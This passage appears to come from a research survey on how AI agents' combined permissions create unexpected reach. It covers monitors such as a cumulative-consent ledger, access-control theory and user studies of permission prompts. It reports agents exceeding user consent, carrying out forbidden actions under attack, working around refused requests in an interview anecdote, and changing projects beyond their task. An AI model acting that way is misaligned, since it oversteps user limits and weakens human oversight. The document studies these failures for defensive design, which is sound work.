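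The theorem shows that a certain kind of monitor would miss leaks of this kind, but not that such leaks are common. The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 80 scheduling runs and found no leaks, which suggests that the true rate for that task is below about 4%. Their first analysis had reported a leak, but the slots offered were identical, and their software was counting a word that happened to appear in different phrasings.

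In a live test of a different failure, the researchers gave an agent running on Qwen3-30B, a fairly small open-weight model, a calendar task in which the user had consented to only limited disclosure. Each disclosure was permitted on its own, but in 22 of 60 runs the agent disclosed more in total than the user had agreed to. A guard that checked each action against the purpose of the task barely helped, and the agent still went over the limit in 20 of 60 runs. A guard that tracked total disclosure prevented every failure and blocked none of 120 harmless runs. The model Gemma 4 never went over the limit, even without a guard.

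These 22 failures are cumulative violations within a single run, so the impossibility result does not apply to them. They are better evidence that checking each action separately misses violations that a monitor with a memory of earlier actions can catch.

### How far the impossibility result goes

Most of the failures that Pandey and colleagues describe can be caught without comparing runs. They divide their policy into eight classes of failure, such as straying from the user's task, using data from the wrong source and going beyond the user's consent. The strongest single-run monitor they consider covers six classes exactly and a seventh with some false alarms, but it cannot catch the eighth, which involves scheduling.

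The researchers say that ordinary approval of each tool call catches none of the eight. That seems too harsh, since a user who remembers what they asked for might well notice an email going to a stranger. The researchers judged six existing safeguards by their published designs, without running the software, so the comparison shows the most each design could catch.

The theorem does not apply to a monitor that can raise false alarms. Such a monitor could block every message the assistant tries to send after seeing the reasons in the calendar. This would stop the leak, but also nearly all the useful messages. A similar rule would make the permission to send mail almost useless for the household assistant, which reads the family's mail before it answers the school.

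Another option is to prevent the leak instead of detecting it. If the scheduling assistant sees only which times are free, the reasons cannot influence the slot it offers. But then it also cannot use those reasons to help the user, for instance by suggesting that they move a haircut but not a funeral.

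## Working out what a set of permissions can do together

Someone has to work out what the four permissions allow in combination before anyone can explain it to the household user, and any mistake will end up in the explanation. The usual approach is to label each tool by what it reads, changes and sends, draw a graph of how information could flow between the tools, and follow the graph to see what the agent could bring about.

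### Labelling the tools

For the household assistant, the labels might look like this:

| Permission | Reads | Changes | Sends | Who else can put text there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read mail | Every message in the account | Nothing | Nothing | Anyone who knows the address |
| Read files | The user's files and files others have shared | Nothing | Nothing | Anyone who shares a file |
| Send mail | Nothing | Nothing directly | Any text, to any address | Nobody |
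| Browse the web | Any page, including the user's signed-in accounts | Whatever a form on those pages can change | Page addresses and form entries, to any website | Anyone who publishes a page |

An analysis of combined reach needs a column for changes because it covers other kinds of harm besides data theft. Zhao and colleagues were studying data theft, so they didn't need that column.

A person can label four familiar tools in a few minutes, but an app that connects to thousands of tools needs software to do it. Ting Yan tested a language model on this job in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* Yan collected 538 tools from 36 MCP servers and had three people independently label 120 of them, deliberately including ambiguous and high-stakes ones. The labels recorded what each tool does (such as read, delete, send or spend), what sensitive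 data it handles, and whether it affects anything beyond the user's own accounts. The model, Claude Sonnet 5, and the human labelers all worked from each tool's name, description and list of inputs. Yan used 20 of the 120 tools to refine the model's instructions and the other 100 for the test.

On those 100 tools, the model chose the right main action 90.0% of the time, but its full set of action labels matched the human set for only 69.0%. On all 120 tools, the model matched the full set for 72.5%, compared with 43.3% for a program that looked for keywords such as "delete". Sorting tools into broad read, write and admin levels, much as OAuth scopes do, is the closest of these methods to what users see on a consent screen, and it matched the full set for only 16.7%.

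The full set of a tool's actions matters because a secondary action may be the dangerous one. If a tool mainly reads documents but can also share them, and it is labelled only "read", the analysis will miss a way for data to get out. Yan measured the effect by simulating users who set a "never" rule for one kind of action. The model's labels let through 14% of the tools the rule should have stopped and blocked 4% of the tools it should have left alone. Referring low-confidence labels to the user cut the 14% to 11% but raised needless interruptions from 4% to 7%. It helped so little because only 3 of the 120 tools fell below the confidence threshold.

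These errors make longer routes more likely to be missed. If each tool on a three-tool route had a 14% chance of lacking the label that matters, and the errors were independent, the analysis would miss about 36% of such routes (1 − 0.86³). The rate for everyday tools may well be lower, since Yan chose hard cases. Yan also had the model label ten difficult tools ten times each, and five received different action labels across runs, while the labels for ten clear tools never changed.

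A stronger model would probably do better, but it could not recover what a description leaves out. Yan's model never looked at a tool's code or at what the tool did when it ran, and nobody checks that a developer's description is complete. Yan concluded that the labels were not reliable enough to act as a security boundary on their own. (Yan's user study avoided the problem by using labels that a researcher had checked.)

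### Drawing the graph and following it

In an ordinary program, one function calls another by name, so software can find the connections by reading the code. Agent tools have no such connections, because the model links them when it chooses the order in which to use them. *Agent Smith in Action* (2026) gives the example of one tool that writes files and another that runs commands. Neither mentions the other, so a standard analysis of their complete code finds no link between them, but an agent can write a harmful program with the first tool and run it with the second.

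The analysis therefore has to infer links from the labels. If one tool writes to a place that another reads, the analysis draws an arrow between them in the graph. The place might be a file, a database, the browser or the conversation. For the household assistant, the conversation alone connects all the tools, because whatever the assistant reads stays in the conversation and can affect what it sends.

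*ACaM* (2026) describes a system that builds this kind of graph from an agent's code. Conventional analysis traces the data first, because language models tend to miss intermediate steps in long chains. A language model then fills in only the parts that require judgment about meaning, and it cannot change anything the conventional analysis has established. If the system can't resolve part of the code, it marks that part "unknown" instead of safe. A summary built on such a graph could at least show the user where the analysis had gaps.

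Once the graph exists, software can compute what is reachable. It starts with what the permissions allow directly, adds everything that these abilities make possible, and repeats until a round adds nothing new:

R(n + 1) = R(n) ∪ {outcomes made possible by what is already in R(n)}

Here, R(0) is what the permissions allow directly. The process always ends if the list of possible outcomes is finite. For the household assistant, it might run like this:

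| Round | New outcomes | What makes them possible |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Read mail and files, send mail, open web pages and fill in forms | The four permissions |
| 1 | Send any message or file to anyone | Reading, plus sending mail or browsing |
| 1 | Get into the user's account at an online shop | Browsing to request a password reset, plus reading mail to find the link |
| 2 | See past orders and buy things with a saved card | The shop account |
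| 3 | Send the list of past orders to a stranger | Past orders, plus sending mail or browsing |
| 4 | Nothing | |

The user never connected the shop to the assistant, but the assistant can still get into the user's shop account because it can request a password reset and read the email in which the shop automatically sends the link. Withdrawing the assistant's permission to read mail would close this route. If the user withdrew only its permission to send mail, the assistant could still get into the account and send the list of orders out through a web form.

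The calculation is reliable only if its rules about the outside world are accurate and complete. The shop route works if the shop resets passwords by email alone, but a bank may also ask for a code from the user's phone. Somebody has to know this and add it. They also have to add the rule that a plumber who gets an email from the user's address may turn up at the house, since no tool's code or description contains that rule.

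### A question with no general answer

The household user's question is an old one in computer science. In *Protection in Operating Systems*, Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman (1976) wrote that people about to grant a right should at least be able to tell whether it could then leak to someone unauthorized, but they proved that no method can determine this in every case.

The model is a table with a row for each user or program and a column for each thing it might use. Each cell lists rights, such as "own" or "read". Commands change the table when certain rights are present. For example, one command lets a file's owner give a friend the right to read it, and others create new rows and columns. A starting table is "safe" for a right if no sequence of commands can put that right in a cell that lacked it.

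The proof uses the Turing machine, an idealized computer that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape:

1. Represent each square of the tape by a row of the table, and the symbol on it by a right in that row.
2. Use another right to mark the machine's position and current state.
3. Write commands that copy the machine's moves, including one that creates a new row whenever the machine needs more tape.
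4. Choose the right that stands for the machine's final state. It can appear in the table only if the machine reaches that state.

A method that could decide safety for every table could therefore decide whether any given Turing machine reaches its final state. Mathematicians had long known that no method can do this, so the safety question is undecidable.

The result means that no single method works for all systems, but it may still be possible to get an answer for a particular system. Harrison and colleagues gave a method for systems in which each command makes only one change, though they considered such systems too limited to be realistic. They also showed that there is a method that always gives an answer if commands can't create anything new, although it may take impractically long to run.

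Other researchers responded with the take-grant model, which represents rights as a graph and fixes the rules for changing it. If Alice has a "take" right over Bob, she can acquire any right he has. If she has a "grant" right over Bob, she can give him any right she has. Users and programs can also create new things and give up rights. Under these rules, whether a right can spread depends on whether certain paths exist in the graph. A computer can check this in time proportional to the graph's size, even though there is no limit on how many new things can be created. Many real systems, however, have rules that the model cannot express.

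The household calculation is decidable because its permissions are fixed and its list of outcomes is finite. It would become harder if the assistant could change permissions itself, for instance by sharing a folder, connecting another service or starting a second agent, since each change could make further changes possible. Even then, an analyst could use an overestimate like Miller's. Wrong labels are a bigger problem than undecidability for someone building a warning today.

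### Kirin's rules for Android apps

A simpler approach is to skip the graph and write down the dangerous combinations in advance. Enck, Ongtang and McDaniel (2009) did this for Android in *On Lightweight Mobile Phone Application Certification*. Their program, Kirin, compared what an app requested at installation with nine rules:

| What the app must not have | Number of rules | What it could otherwise do |
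|---|---|---|
| Permission to turn on debugging for other apps | 1 | Interfere with those apps |
| A way to detect phone calls, audio recording and internet access | 2 | Eavesdrop on calls |
| Location, internet access and the ability to start with the phone | 2 | Track the user continuously |
| Permission to write text messages, plus permission to receive or send them | 2 | Tamper with messages or hide ones it has sent |
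| Permission to install and remove shortcuts | 1 | Replace a shortcut with one to a malicious app |
| Permission to set default apps, plus a component that handles calls | 1 | Take over outgoing calls |

Eight of the nine rules describe a combination. Recording audio is normal for a voice recorder, for example, and becomes a wiretap only if the app can also detect when a call is in progress and send the recording somewhere.

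The researchers ran Kirin on 311 of the most popular apps in Android's official store, and it flagged ten, or about 3%. On closer inspection, five had functions dangerous enough to call for extreme caution. The other five had a reasonable need for the dangerous combination of permissions they requested. Kirin could not distinguish the two groups because it checked only what an app requested, not what the app did.

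A rule for agents based on Willison's three-feature test would be less useful than Kirin's rules, which were useful because few popular apps broke them. An assistant that reads and replies to mail would break the agent rule, so the warning would appear on almost every useful assistant.

### Deriving prompts from a program's types

Kirin relied on the developer's list of requests, which may not match what the program does. In *Security Types for Usable Permissions Prompts*, Glascott, Gouni and Aldrich (2025) propose deriving the prompts from the program itself. Their design uses types, which are labels that a programming language attaches to data and that a checker can use to find mistakes before the program runs. In this case, the type records where the data came from.

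Suppose an app reads the phone's location, opens a connection to Google and requests permission to send the location over it. The checker traces the data back to its source and records that the request pairs location with Google. The prompt can then show that the app would share the user's location with Google, and the developer cannot accidentally mislabel the data. The checker also lists in advance every permission request the app might make.

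With this list, the system can combine prompts. A video-calling app needs the camera and the microphone for the same purpose, so one prompt can cover both. Glascott and colleagues require that a merged prompt keep the information from each request, and that high-risk requests stay separate. The risk rule still needs work, because they use separate prompts for location and health data in a fitness app on the grounds that both are high-risk, but their list puts both in the middle tier, alongside the camera and microphone that they merge. They have not yet tested the prompts with users.

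For an AI agent, the checker could follow data through the ordinary code, but it would have to treat the model's output as depending on everything the model has read. For the household assistant, the checker would therefore pair each of three sources (mail, files and web pages) with both destinations (email recipients and websites). All six pairs are correct, but the user learns little more from them than that anything may go anywhere. Types would be more useful for the software around the model. For instance, if a tool could send mail only to the school, the checker could verify this and the prompt could include that guarantee.

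### Overlapping grants

Users also need to know what an agent can still do after they remove a permission. Sharma and Grossman (2026), in *AC4A*, built a system in which a user can grant access to part of a service, such as one month of a calendar. When the agent makes a request, the system subtracts each grant from what the request needs:

remaining need = need − grant 1 − grant 2 − …

The system subtracts what the user has granted from what the agent requests, and allows the request only if nothing remains. If the agent asks for 1 January to 15 February and the user has granted only January, the first half of February remains, so the system refuses the request and can show the user what was missing.

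Grants can overlap. Suppose the user lets an agent read the calendar for October 2026 and later for all of 2026, and both grants stay on the list. If the user then removes the October grant, the agent can still read October, because the grant for the year covers it. (If the user had granted the year first, the system would have warned that the October grant was redundant.) Sharma and Grossman leave it to the user to manage such overlaps. A user who sees October disappear from the list could easily believe that October is now private. To tell the user correctly what the agent can still read, the system would have to check the remaining grants.

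Some overlaps are harder to spot. A credit card's last five transactions may also be its January transactions. An app can recognize this, or treat the two as unrelated and refuse a request for January from an agent that has access only to the latest five. Sharma and Grossman accept both designs, since neither lets the agent make a request beyond its grants. But an explanation based on the second design would be misleading, because it would suggest that the agent can't see the January purchases when it can read them as the latest five.

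AC4A also depends on each app to report correctly what a request needs. If a calendar app reported that a request needed only January's data but also returned some of February's, AC4A would let an agent with permission only for January see the February data.

### Following the data at action time

An analysis done when permissions are granted has to consider everything the agent might do. When the agent is about to act, software can also use a record of what it has already done. Hossain and colleagues built a monitor called the Cumulative Consent Ledger, which supplies the facts for an approval screen and can block actions by itself. It records what the agent's tools did and ignores the agent's own account.

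The monitor keeps the lineage of every file or message. When the agent makes a new item z from items x and y, the rule is:

lineage(z) ⊇ lineage(x) ∪ lineage(y)

In the invoice case, report.csv inherits the lineage of the raw invoice rows, whatever the agent calls the file. The rule is deliberately cautious, since it doesn't require anything from x to end up in z. If the household assistant used both the insurance policy and the school's email to write a reply, the reply's lineage would include the policy even if the reply mentioned only the school trip.

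In ChainCaps, Jiang and colleagues apply the same idea to where data may go. Each piece of data carries a list of allowed destinations, and anything made from several pieces may go only to destinations on all their lists. If the policy may go to the user and the insurer, and the school's email may go to the user and the school, a message built from both may go only to the user. As the agent works, the list of allowed destinations can only shrink. This protection covers only data that the software can detect moving between tools, and it relies on the original lists being right.

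Before an important action, the Ledger's monitor compares the likely effect with the user's instructions. It returns "unknown" if the lineage is incomplete, "violation" if the effect would break the instructions, and "allowed" otherwise. The separate "unknown" verdict prevents missing evidence from counting as proof of safety.

Hossain and colleagues tested the monitor on 120 violations and 120 matching harmless actions, which they generated from 24 pairs of scenarios. It flagged 107 of the violations (89.2%), including 95.0% of local violations and 86.2% of cumulative ones. It returned "unknown" for another six and missed seven. Since the researchers also block unknowns, the monitor would have stopped 113 violations. Among the harmless actions, it raised five false alarms and returned "unknown" twice.

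They then removed parts of the monitor to see which ones mattered, and also made its job harder:

| Version of the monitor | Cumulative violations caught (of 80) | False alarms (of 120) |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 69 | 5 |
| Without links between items and their sources | 48 | 6 |
| Without memory of earlier steps | 16 | 3 |
| Without the user's instructions | 30 | 15 |
| Against attacks adapted to the monitor | 60 | 5 |
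| With part of the record missing | 51 | 8 |

Without memory, the monitor caught only one in five cumulative violations, as expected if the evidence lies in earlier steps. Removing the user's instructions made the monitor miss more violations and tripled its false alarms. So a general warning that an action is sensitive is a poor substitute for checking the action against what this user asked for.

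In full runs with two small open-weight models, the agents carried out forbidden actions in 52 and 58 of 120 attacks. When the monitor blocked violations and unknowns, this fell to 6 and 7. The monitor slightly reduced the number of harmless tasks completed, from 104 to 100 of 120 for one agent and from 110 to 106 for the other. But when part of the record was missing, blocking every unknown reduced completion to 76.7%. This is a serious concern for a household assistant, because its mail, files and browser may come from different companies that don't share complete records.

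### What is possible and what is likely

A warning about everything an agent could do will rarely omit the harm that happens, but it may be too broad to help anyone decide. "This assistant could send anything it reads to anyone" is true of the household assistant and most of its competitors. A warning about only what is likely would be shorter and differ more between products. But the likelihood changes when attackers find better wording or the company switches models, even though the user's permissions stay the same.

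False alarms are a bigger problem in everyday use than in tests, because violations are presumably much rarer. In the Ledger's test, half the actions were violations, and 95.5% of the alarms were correct. Suppose that one action in a thousand is a violation and the monitor's error rates stay the same. Out of 10,000 actions, it would catch about 9 of the 10 violations and raise about 416 false alarms, so only about one alarm in 47 would be correct. The one-in-a-thousand rate is made up, but any low rate gives a similar result.

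Some designers leave the choice to whoever is responsible for security. Parisel (2026), in *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI*, draws a graph of a company's agents and includes an arrow from one agent to another only if two conditions hold. The agents must have a point of contact, such as a file that the first can write and the second can read, and the link must score at least a chosen threshold θ. For each pair of things that the first agent can write and the second can read, the score is

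F × 2^−(2D + 1)

and the link takes the highest score of any pair. D is the depth, in the company's structure, of the smallest unit that contains both things, with the whole company at 0. F runs from 1 to 2 and is higher for more sensitive material. Two things in different departments score between 0.5 and 1, and two in the same department (D = 1) score at most 0.25. A threshold of 0.3 therefore hides links within a department, and a threshold of 0.1 brings them back.

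The threshold makes the trade-off visible, but the score measures only how far apart two things are in the company and how sensitive they are. Parisel cautions that it is not evidence that data flows along a link. A link that attackers use every week could fall below the threshold because both ends are in the same department.

Another way to shorten a warning is to report only what a new permission adds to the permissions P that the user has already granted:

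added reach = reach(P and the new permission) − reach(P)

A warning could list only what a new permission adds. When the household user is about to allow browsing, the warning would leave out the assistant's existing ability to email any file to anyone and include the new route into the shop account. This approach doesn't require guessing how likely each outcome is, but it assumes that the user understood the earlier warnings and remembers them.

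## What people understand of the permissions they grant

Since 2011, researchers have tested whether people understand the permissions they grant, mostly on smartphones, and most people do badly. But the tests usually cover one permission at a time, so they show little about whether people can work out what several permissions allow together.

### The list before installing an app

In 2011, Android phones listed an app's permissions just before the user installed the app. The user could accept the whole list or cancel. Android had more than 100 permissions, and the list grouped those the app requested under large headings such as "Your messages", with a smaller label for each permission.

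In *Android Permissions*, Felt, Ha and colleagues (2012) studied whether people noticed, understood and acted on this list. They advertised an internet survey inside Android apps in the United States and Canada and collected 308 valid responses. Of these respondents, 17.5% said they had looked at permissions the last time they installed an app. Each respondent was also given three quiz questions drawn at random from a set of eleven. Each question showed one permission and listed four things it might allow, along with "none of these" and "I don't know". Of the 302 people who answered all three questions, only 8 (2.6%) got them all right.

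People may misreport their habits, so the researchers also watched 25 Android users from the San Francisco area choose and install a coupon app. The participants used their own phones and did not know the study was about security. The researchers left out one person who had never installed an app without help. Of the other 24, 4 (17%) looked at the permissions, 10 skipped the list but knew it was there, and 10 did not know it existed.

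*Making Smartphone Application Permissions Meaningful for the Average User* (Chamseddine and Candea, 2012) misreports these figures. According to the paper, only 17% of users were aware of the list and, of those, only 3% had some understanding of it. In the laboratory study, 58% of participants were aware of the list, and 17% looked at it during one installation. The 3% is a share of everyone who took the quiz, not of the people who looked, and it counts only perfect scores, which is a much stricter standard than "some understanding".

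A quiz answer counted as correct only if it included every right choice and no wrong one. By this standard, 21% of answers were correct, but 53% included at least one right choice. Many people knew roughly what a permission was about but misjudged its limits. For example, 12 of about 100 respondents thought that permission to read the calendar let an app add events to it. The headings caused some of the mistakes. Permission to place phone calls appeared under "Services that cost you money", and 27 respondents thought it let an app charge purchases to their credit card. Only 30 knew that it let the app place calls.

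Felt and colleagues asked each laboratory participant to read out and explain the permissions of an app they had recently used, expecting people to do better with an app they knew. On average, participants explained 39% of the permissions correctly. A quarter of the time, they read a permission aloud and could not describe it at all. Survey respondents who had owned an Android phone for longer scored no better on the quiz, so practice with the phone doesn't seem to help much either.

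Six of the 25 participants explained at least 70% of their app's permissions correctly, and five of these six had looked at permission lists before or during the study. The researchers suggested that such a minority could protect everyone else by writing reviews. This would work less well for an AI agent, because a reviewer can warn people that a mail connector requests too much access but can't know which other permissions each reader has already granted.

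Some people turn down permissions they do not understand. Five laboratory participants described apps they had decided against because of the permissions, but one of the five could not explain any permission correctly, and another correctly explained two of seven.

In *A Conundrum of Permissions*, Kelley, Consolvo and colleagues (2012) studied the same screen through twenty interviews. Interviews can't establish how common a misunderstanding is. The researchers say the screen should help the user decide whether to trust the app not to damage the phone's security, and whether to share information with the app and its developer. Both decisions are about the app as a whole, but the screen lists its permissions separately.

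### Requests while an app is running

Android later began asking for permissions while people were using an app, as iPhones already did. This should help because users can see what the app is doing when it asks, but apps also do a lot out of sight. Shortly before the change, Wijesekera, Baokar and colleagues (2015), in *Android Permissions Remystified*, gave 36 people modified phones to use for a week. The phones recorded apps using permission-protected data or features 27 million times, or more than 100,000 times per person per day. In three quarters of these cases, the user had no visible sign that the app was running.

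The phones also took occasional screenshots when an app used one of 12 sensitive permissions, such as location or text messages. At the end of the week, participants looked at 423 of these screenshots and chose from five options what the app had been doing. They were right 44% of the time if the app was on the screen and 29% if it was in the background, compared with the 20% expected from guessing.

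After learning the answers, participants said they would have blocked 149 of the 423 requests (35%), and 30 of the 36 would have blocked at least one. For about half of these requests, they thought the app didn't need the data for its job. One participant could not see why an alarm clock needed their location. So participants had clear views about what their apps should do, but they had few chances to notice on their phones when an app did something else. The household assistant would also do most of its reading where its users can't see it.

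Shen, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *Can Systems Explain Permissions Better?*, tested the newer prompts on 359 people from an online marketplace for small paid tasks, half with Android phones and half with iPhones. Each person saw four prompts and selected everything an app could do after the user pressed "Allow". Only 22 people (6.1%) got all four right, but the others may still have understood part of what they were allowing. Someone with an even chance on each question would get all four right about 6% of the time (0.5⁴), and about a third of the Android users made no wrong choices but missed some correct ones.

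The newer prompts each cover a group of permissions, and a group may contain more than its name suggests. Pressing "Allow" on Android's prompt to "make and manage phone calls" also let an app read the phone's unique ID, which it could use to track the owner. Of the people who saw this prompt, 76.5% did not know it gave access to the ID. Some people also overestimated what a permission allowed. Across both kinds of phone, 37% thought that permission to take pictures would let an app look through existing ones, which requires a separate permission.

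Many users also misunderstood how permissions are granted. Among the Android users, 38.3% expected older apps to ask again once they were running, although accepting the notice before the download had already granted all the permissions. On iPhones, the app's developer writes a short explanation that appears in the prompt, but more than half of the iPhone users did not know this, mostly because they thought the explanation came from the phone's system. Users of AI agents could easily make the same mistake, since developers also write the descriptions of the agents' tools.

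Better wording may prevent some of these errors. Among the iPhone users who saw the location prompt, 83% knew that "Always allow" covered times when the app was in the background. That prompt also had a button for allowing access only while using the app, which made the difference visible. According to Shen and colleagues, a 2013 study found that only 17% of users knew background apps might have the same access as apps on the screen. The two studies had different participants and questions, so the button may not explain the whole improvement.

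Shen and colleagues also looked at whether people who understand a request decide differently. They showed 1,200 people requests from three invented apps, asked them to allow or deny each one, and then tested whether they understood it.

| Request | Phone | Share who allowed it, among people who understood | Share who allowed it, among people who did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restaurant finder wants contacts | Android | 51.3% | 47.1% |
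| | iPhone | 42.1% | 44.3% |
| Ride-sharing app wants the calendar | Android | 58.4% | 66.0% |
| | iPhone | 56.2% | 66.4% |
| Energy company's app wants location | Android | 73.7% | 82.7% |
| | iPhone | 74.3% | 79.8% |

In five of the six comparisons, people who understood the request were less likely to allow it, and three of these differences were statistically significant. The largest difference was about 10 percentage points. Understanding may not make people more careful, since careful people may learn more about permissions. In most cases, the majority of those who understood the request still allowed it. If this also holds for agents, explaining permissions better will change some decisions but not most of them.

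Few people review the permissions they have already granted. Of the 20 people whom Shen and colleagues interviewed separately, 16 could find their phone's permission settings without help, but only two checked them regularly. When the interviewers had them look, five quickly spotted a permission they had not expected an app to have. A household user who grants an agent four permissions over several weeks could easily lose track of them too.

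### Newer devices and AI agents

People may not do much better with new technology. In *User Comprehension and Comfort with Eye-Tracking and Hand-Tracking Permissions in Augmented Reality*, Cheng, Sim and colleagues (2025) studied headsets that show digital images over the wearer's real surroundings and follow the wearer's eyes and hands. They surveyed 280 American adults who had never used these headsets. Each participant saw permission screens from Microsoft's HoloLens 2, Meta's Quest Pro or Apple's Vision Pro, then marked statements as "true", "false" or "I don't know".

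Participants knew more about what the sensors were for than about what happened to the data. They correctly answered 52.8% of the questions about the uses of eye tracking and 58.0% of those about hand tracking, but only 32.4% and 30.0% of the questions about privacy. For instance, everyone who saw the Quest Pro's screens knew that the headset could recognize hand gestures, but about 70% did not know that it sent eye-tracking data to Meta's servers. Some participants were too suspicious. Meta states that it does not keep images of the wearer's eyes, but only 14.8% of the Quest Pro group knew this.

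People who felt better informed about the privacy risks also tended to feel more comfortable with the headset (a correlation of about 0.6). Since their answers on privacy were mostly wrong or "I don't know", a user's comfort with a permission is a poor sign of how well they understand it.

Average scores from online surveys may hide people who understand much less. *(Mis-)Informed Consent* (2026) examined how loan, gambling and trading apps exploit people with limited literacy, and found that 85% of the participants in its user study did not understand basic app permissions. That figure should not be generalized to the public, but companies also offer assistants to people with limited literacy.

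Some of the most recent evidence on AI agents comes from people who work in software. *Let the Agent Do It?* is based on interviews with 18 practitioners between June and August 2026 and a survey of 115 others, recruited through professional contacts and social media. In the survey, 73.0% said they fully understood what their agents did, but almost half of the interviewees described their understanding as partial or said they had none.

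The survey did not test knowledge, so the 73.0% measures confidence. That confidence seems to have limits, since 62.6% of respondents sometimes doubted whether an agent was doing what it claimed. People with software experience can also misunderstand permissions. One participant in the 2011 laboratory study had done some Android development but was wrong about whether an app on his own phone could send text messages.

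Of the 107 practitioners who answered the questions about permissions, 98.1% were more willing to grant access if it was read-only, and 76.6% checked requests more carefully if they involved writing, deleting or gaining higher privileges. This makes sense for a single permission, because an agent that can only read cannot damage anything. But read access can supply two of the three features in Willison's test, so a user who judged permissions this way would look closely only at the third, the ability to send data out.

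In the survey, 58.9% of practitioners said they would never give an agent access to email or other personal information. They were probably thinking of agents that write code, which have little need for email. But an assistant that couldn't read email would be almost useless to a household user who wants help with bills.

### Understanding each permission and understanding the set

These studies show that many people misunderstand individual permissions. It is tempting to conclude that people can't foresee what several permissions allow together, but this is a separate skill. Someone might know exactly what "read files" and "send mail" mean and never consider that the assistant could send the files. Leaving lucky guesses aside, the relation is:

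P(foresees the combined effect) = P(understands both permissions) × P(makes the connection, if they understand both)

If few people foresee what an agent's permissions allow in combination, they may not understand the separate permissions, or they may understand them but not make the connection. Clearer labels would help with the first problem. The second requires a consequence summary, a plain-language statement of the permissions' combined effect.

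The 2011 quiz gives a rough measure of the first factor. To upload a user's contacts, an app needs permission to read them and permission to use the internet. About 60% of the respondents who saw the contacts permission knew that it let an app read their contact list. Only 41% of those who saw "Full Internet access" knew that it let an app send information to its own server. Different people got different questions, so the share who would have known both is unknown, but it can't have been much more than 41%. Most respondents would therefore have missed the danger even if they were able to connect permissions they understood.

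To test whether people can work out what permissions allow in combination, a researcher would have to find people who understand each of two permissions and ask them what an app could do with both. The quizzes on phones and headsets didn't do this, since each question was about a single permission or prompt. Chamseddine and Candea assert that combinations are hard to reason about even for people who understand each permission, and that in their experience technical users also rely on intuition. This is plausible, but they offer no data.

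Felt and colleagues came closest in their laboratory study. After participants had gone through all the permissions of an app on their own phone, the researchers asked whether the app could send text messages without their knowledge. The participants now had to judge the whole list:

| | Said yes | Said no | Unsure |
|---|---|---|---|
| App could send text messages (4 people) | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| App could not (21 people) | 11 | 8 | 2 |

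Only 9 of the 25 were right, which is no better than guessing. Three of the four people whose apps could send messages thought the apps couldn't. One of them had asked the researchers about that permission a few minutes earlier and correctly repeated their explanation. Another knew that her app sent messages, because she had used it for that, but believed it would always ask her first.

Among people whose apps could not send messages, the most common mistake was to assume that another permission allowed it. One participant thought the app could send a text by combining its access to personal information, phone calls and the network. Those permissions did not allow this, even together, but to realize that, the participant would have needed to know that Android had a separate permission for sending messages and that the app lacked it. Felt and colleagues concluded that people cannot reason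 about permissions that are absent from a list.

The test is limited evidence of how well people understand what permissions allow in combination. It involved 25 people, and only four had an app that could send messages. Android also controlled text messages with a single permission, so participants could have answered correctly by looking for one line on the list. Working out that an assistant could leak an insurance policy is harder, because no line mentions it. If people do no better than guessing on the easier task, they are unlikely to do well on the harder one, but the study didn't show this directly.

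The wrong answers also suggest a problem with warnings. About half of the people whose apps couldn't send messages believed the apps could. As Felt and colleagues point out, someone who thinks every app has dangerous powers has little reason to read about the powers of a particular one. Similarly, a user who assumes an AI assistant can do anything would learn nothing from a warning that it can send their files to strangers. They might learn more from being told what it cannot do, such as send a message they haven't seen.

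### Connected accounts, refused requests and inferences

Permissions for online accounts are more like those of the household assistant, and some combinations are common. Two Six Technologies' *API Privacy* examined 987 apps from Google's marketplace for add-ons to its office software. It found that 481 asked to connect to an external service, and 21% of those (about 100 apps) also had full access to the user's Google Drive. An app with both permissions could send the user's files to the external service. The study doesn't measure how many people recognize this combination.

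In *Security and Privacy Perceptions of Third-Party Application Access for Google Accounts*, Balash, Wu and colleagues (2021) studied how people view the apps they have connected to their Google accounts. According to the study's *Artifact Appendix*, 432 people answered a first survey, and the researchers invited 214 of them back to install a browser extension that read the list of apps with access to their accounts. The same method would suit a test of whether people understand what permissions allow in combination. Researchers could pick an app from each person's own list and ask what it could do with all its permissions, rather than ask about an invented app that the person has no reason to care about.

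The evidence on AI agents so far consists of individual stories. One interviewee in *Let the Agent Do It?* was using an agent to fix a program and refused several of its requests. The agent eventually stopped asking but kept working, and the interviewee concluded that it had found a way around the refusals. The researchers note that an agent may legitimately look for another way to finish a task. But the interviewee could not tell whether the new way respected the limits they had meant to set. They had expected that refusing particular actions would prevent a result, but the agent's other permissions may still have allowed it.

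Another interviewee gave an agent access to a whole workspace so it could change one project, and it changed others too. This case is simpler because the single permission already covered every project. Both stories come from professionals who were working with the agent and noticed that something was wrong. A household user who lets an assistant answer mail in the background might not notice.

People might also fail to foresee what someone could infer from their data. Cheng and colleagues cite research showing that eye-tracking data can reveal a person's age, gender and interests. But they asked participants about what the headsets could do and where the data went, so someone could answer every question correctly without knowing that such inferences were possible. Inferences are even harder to predict when an assistant can read several kinds of records. In the expense-report example, the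 user may well have known which records the assistant could read without realizing what those records revealed together.

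## Ways to put combined reach into plain language

Software can work out that the household assistant could email the insurance policy to a stranger or get into the user's shop account, but its output is a graph or a long list of outcomes, and someone deciding whether to press "Allow" needs a short description. Designers have found several ways to shorten this kind of information, and each leaves out something different. The table gives example wording for five of them, describing the assistant after the user has granted all four permissions.

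| Form | What the user would read | Words |
|---|---|---|
| Merged list | "Household Assistant can: view your email messages and settings; see the files in your online storage; send email on your behalf; browse the web for you." | 26 |
| Risk score | "Privacy rating: 1 out of 5." | 6 |
| Consequence categories | "Reads private data: yes. Sends to others: yes. Spends money: yes. Deletes things: yes." | 14 |
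| Personal example | "Household Assistant could email your file 'Passport scan.pdf' to a stranger." | 11 |
| One sentence | "Household Assistant can send anything in your mail or files to anyone, and a stranger's email could make it do so." | 21 |

A sixth form, a table of effective permissions, shows what the assistant can really do with each thing once its permissions combine. It takes 33 words:

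| | See | Change or delete | Send to others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mail | Yes | In a signed-in browser | Yes |
| Files | Yes | In a signed-in browser | Yes |
| Online shop | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Bank | Not known | Not known | Not known |

### Lists, scores and categories

The merged list is the smallest change from current consent screens. It puts permissions that the user granted on different days in one place, where the user can check each line against the account settings. But no line mentions sending files to strangers, so the user still has to work out that the permissions together allow it. In the laboratory test by Felt and colleagues, people did no better than guessing when they judged a whole list, even though a single line held the answer. A merged list helps people who have forgotten what they granted, but it doesn't help those who can't tell what the permissions allow in combination.

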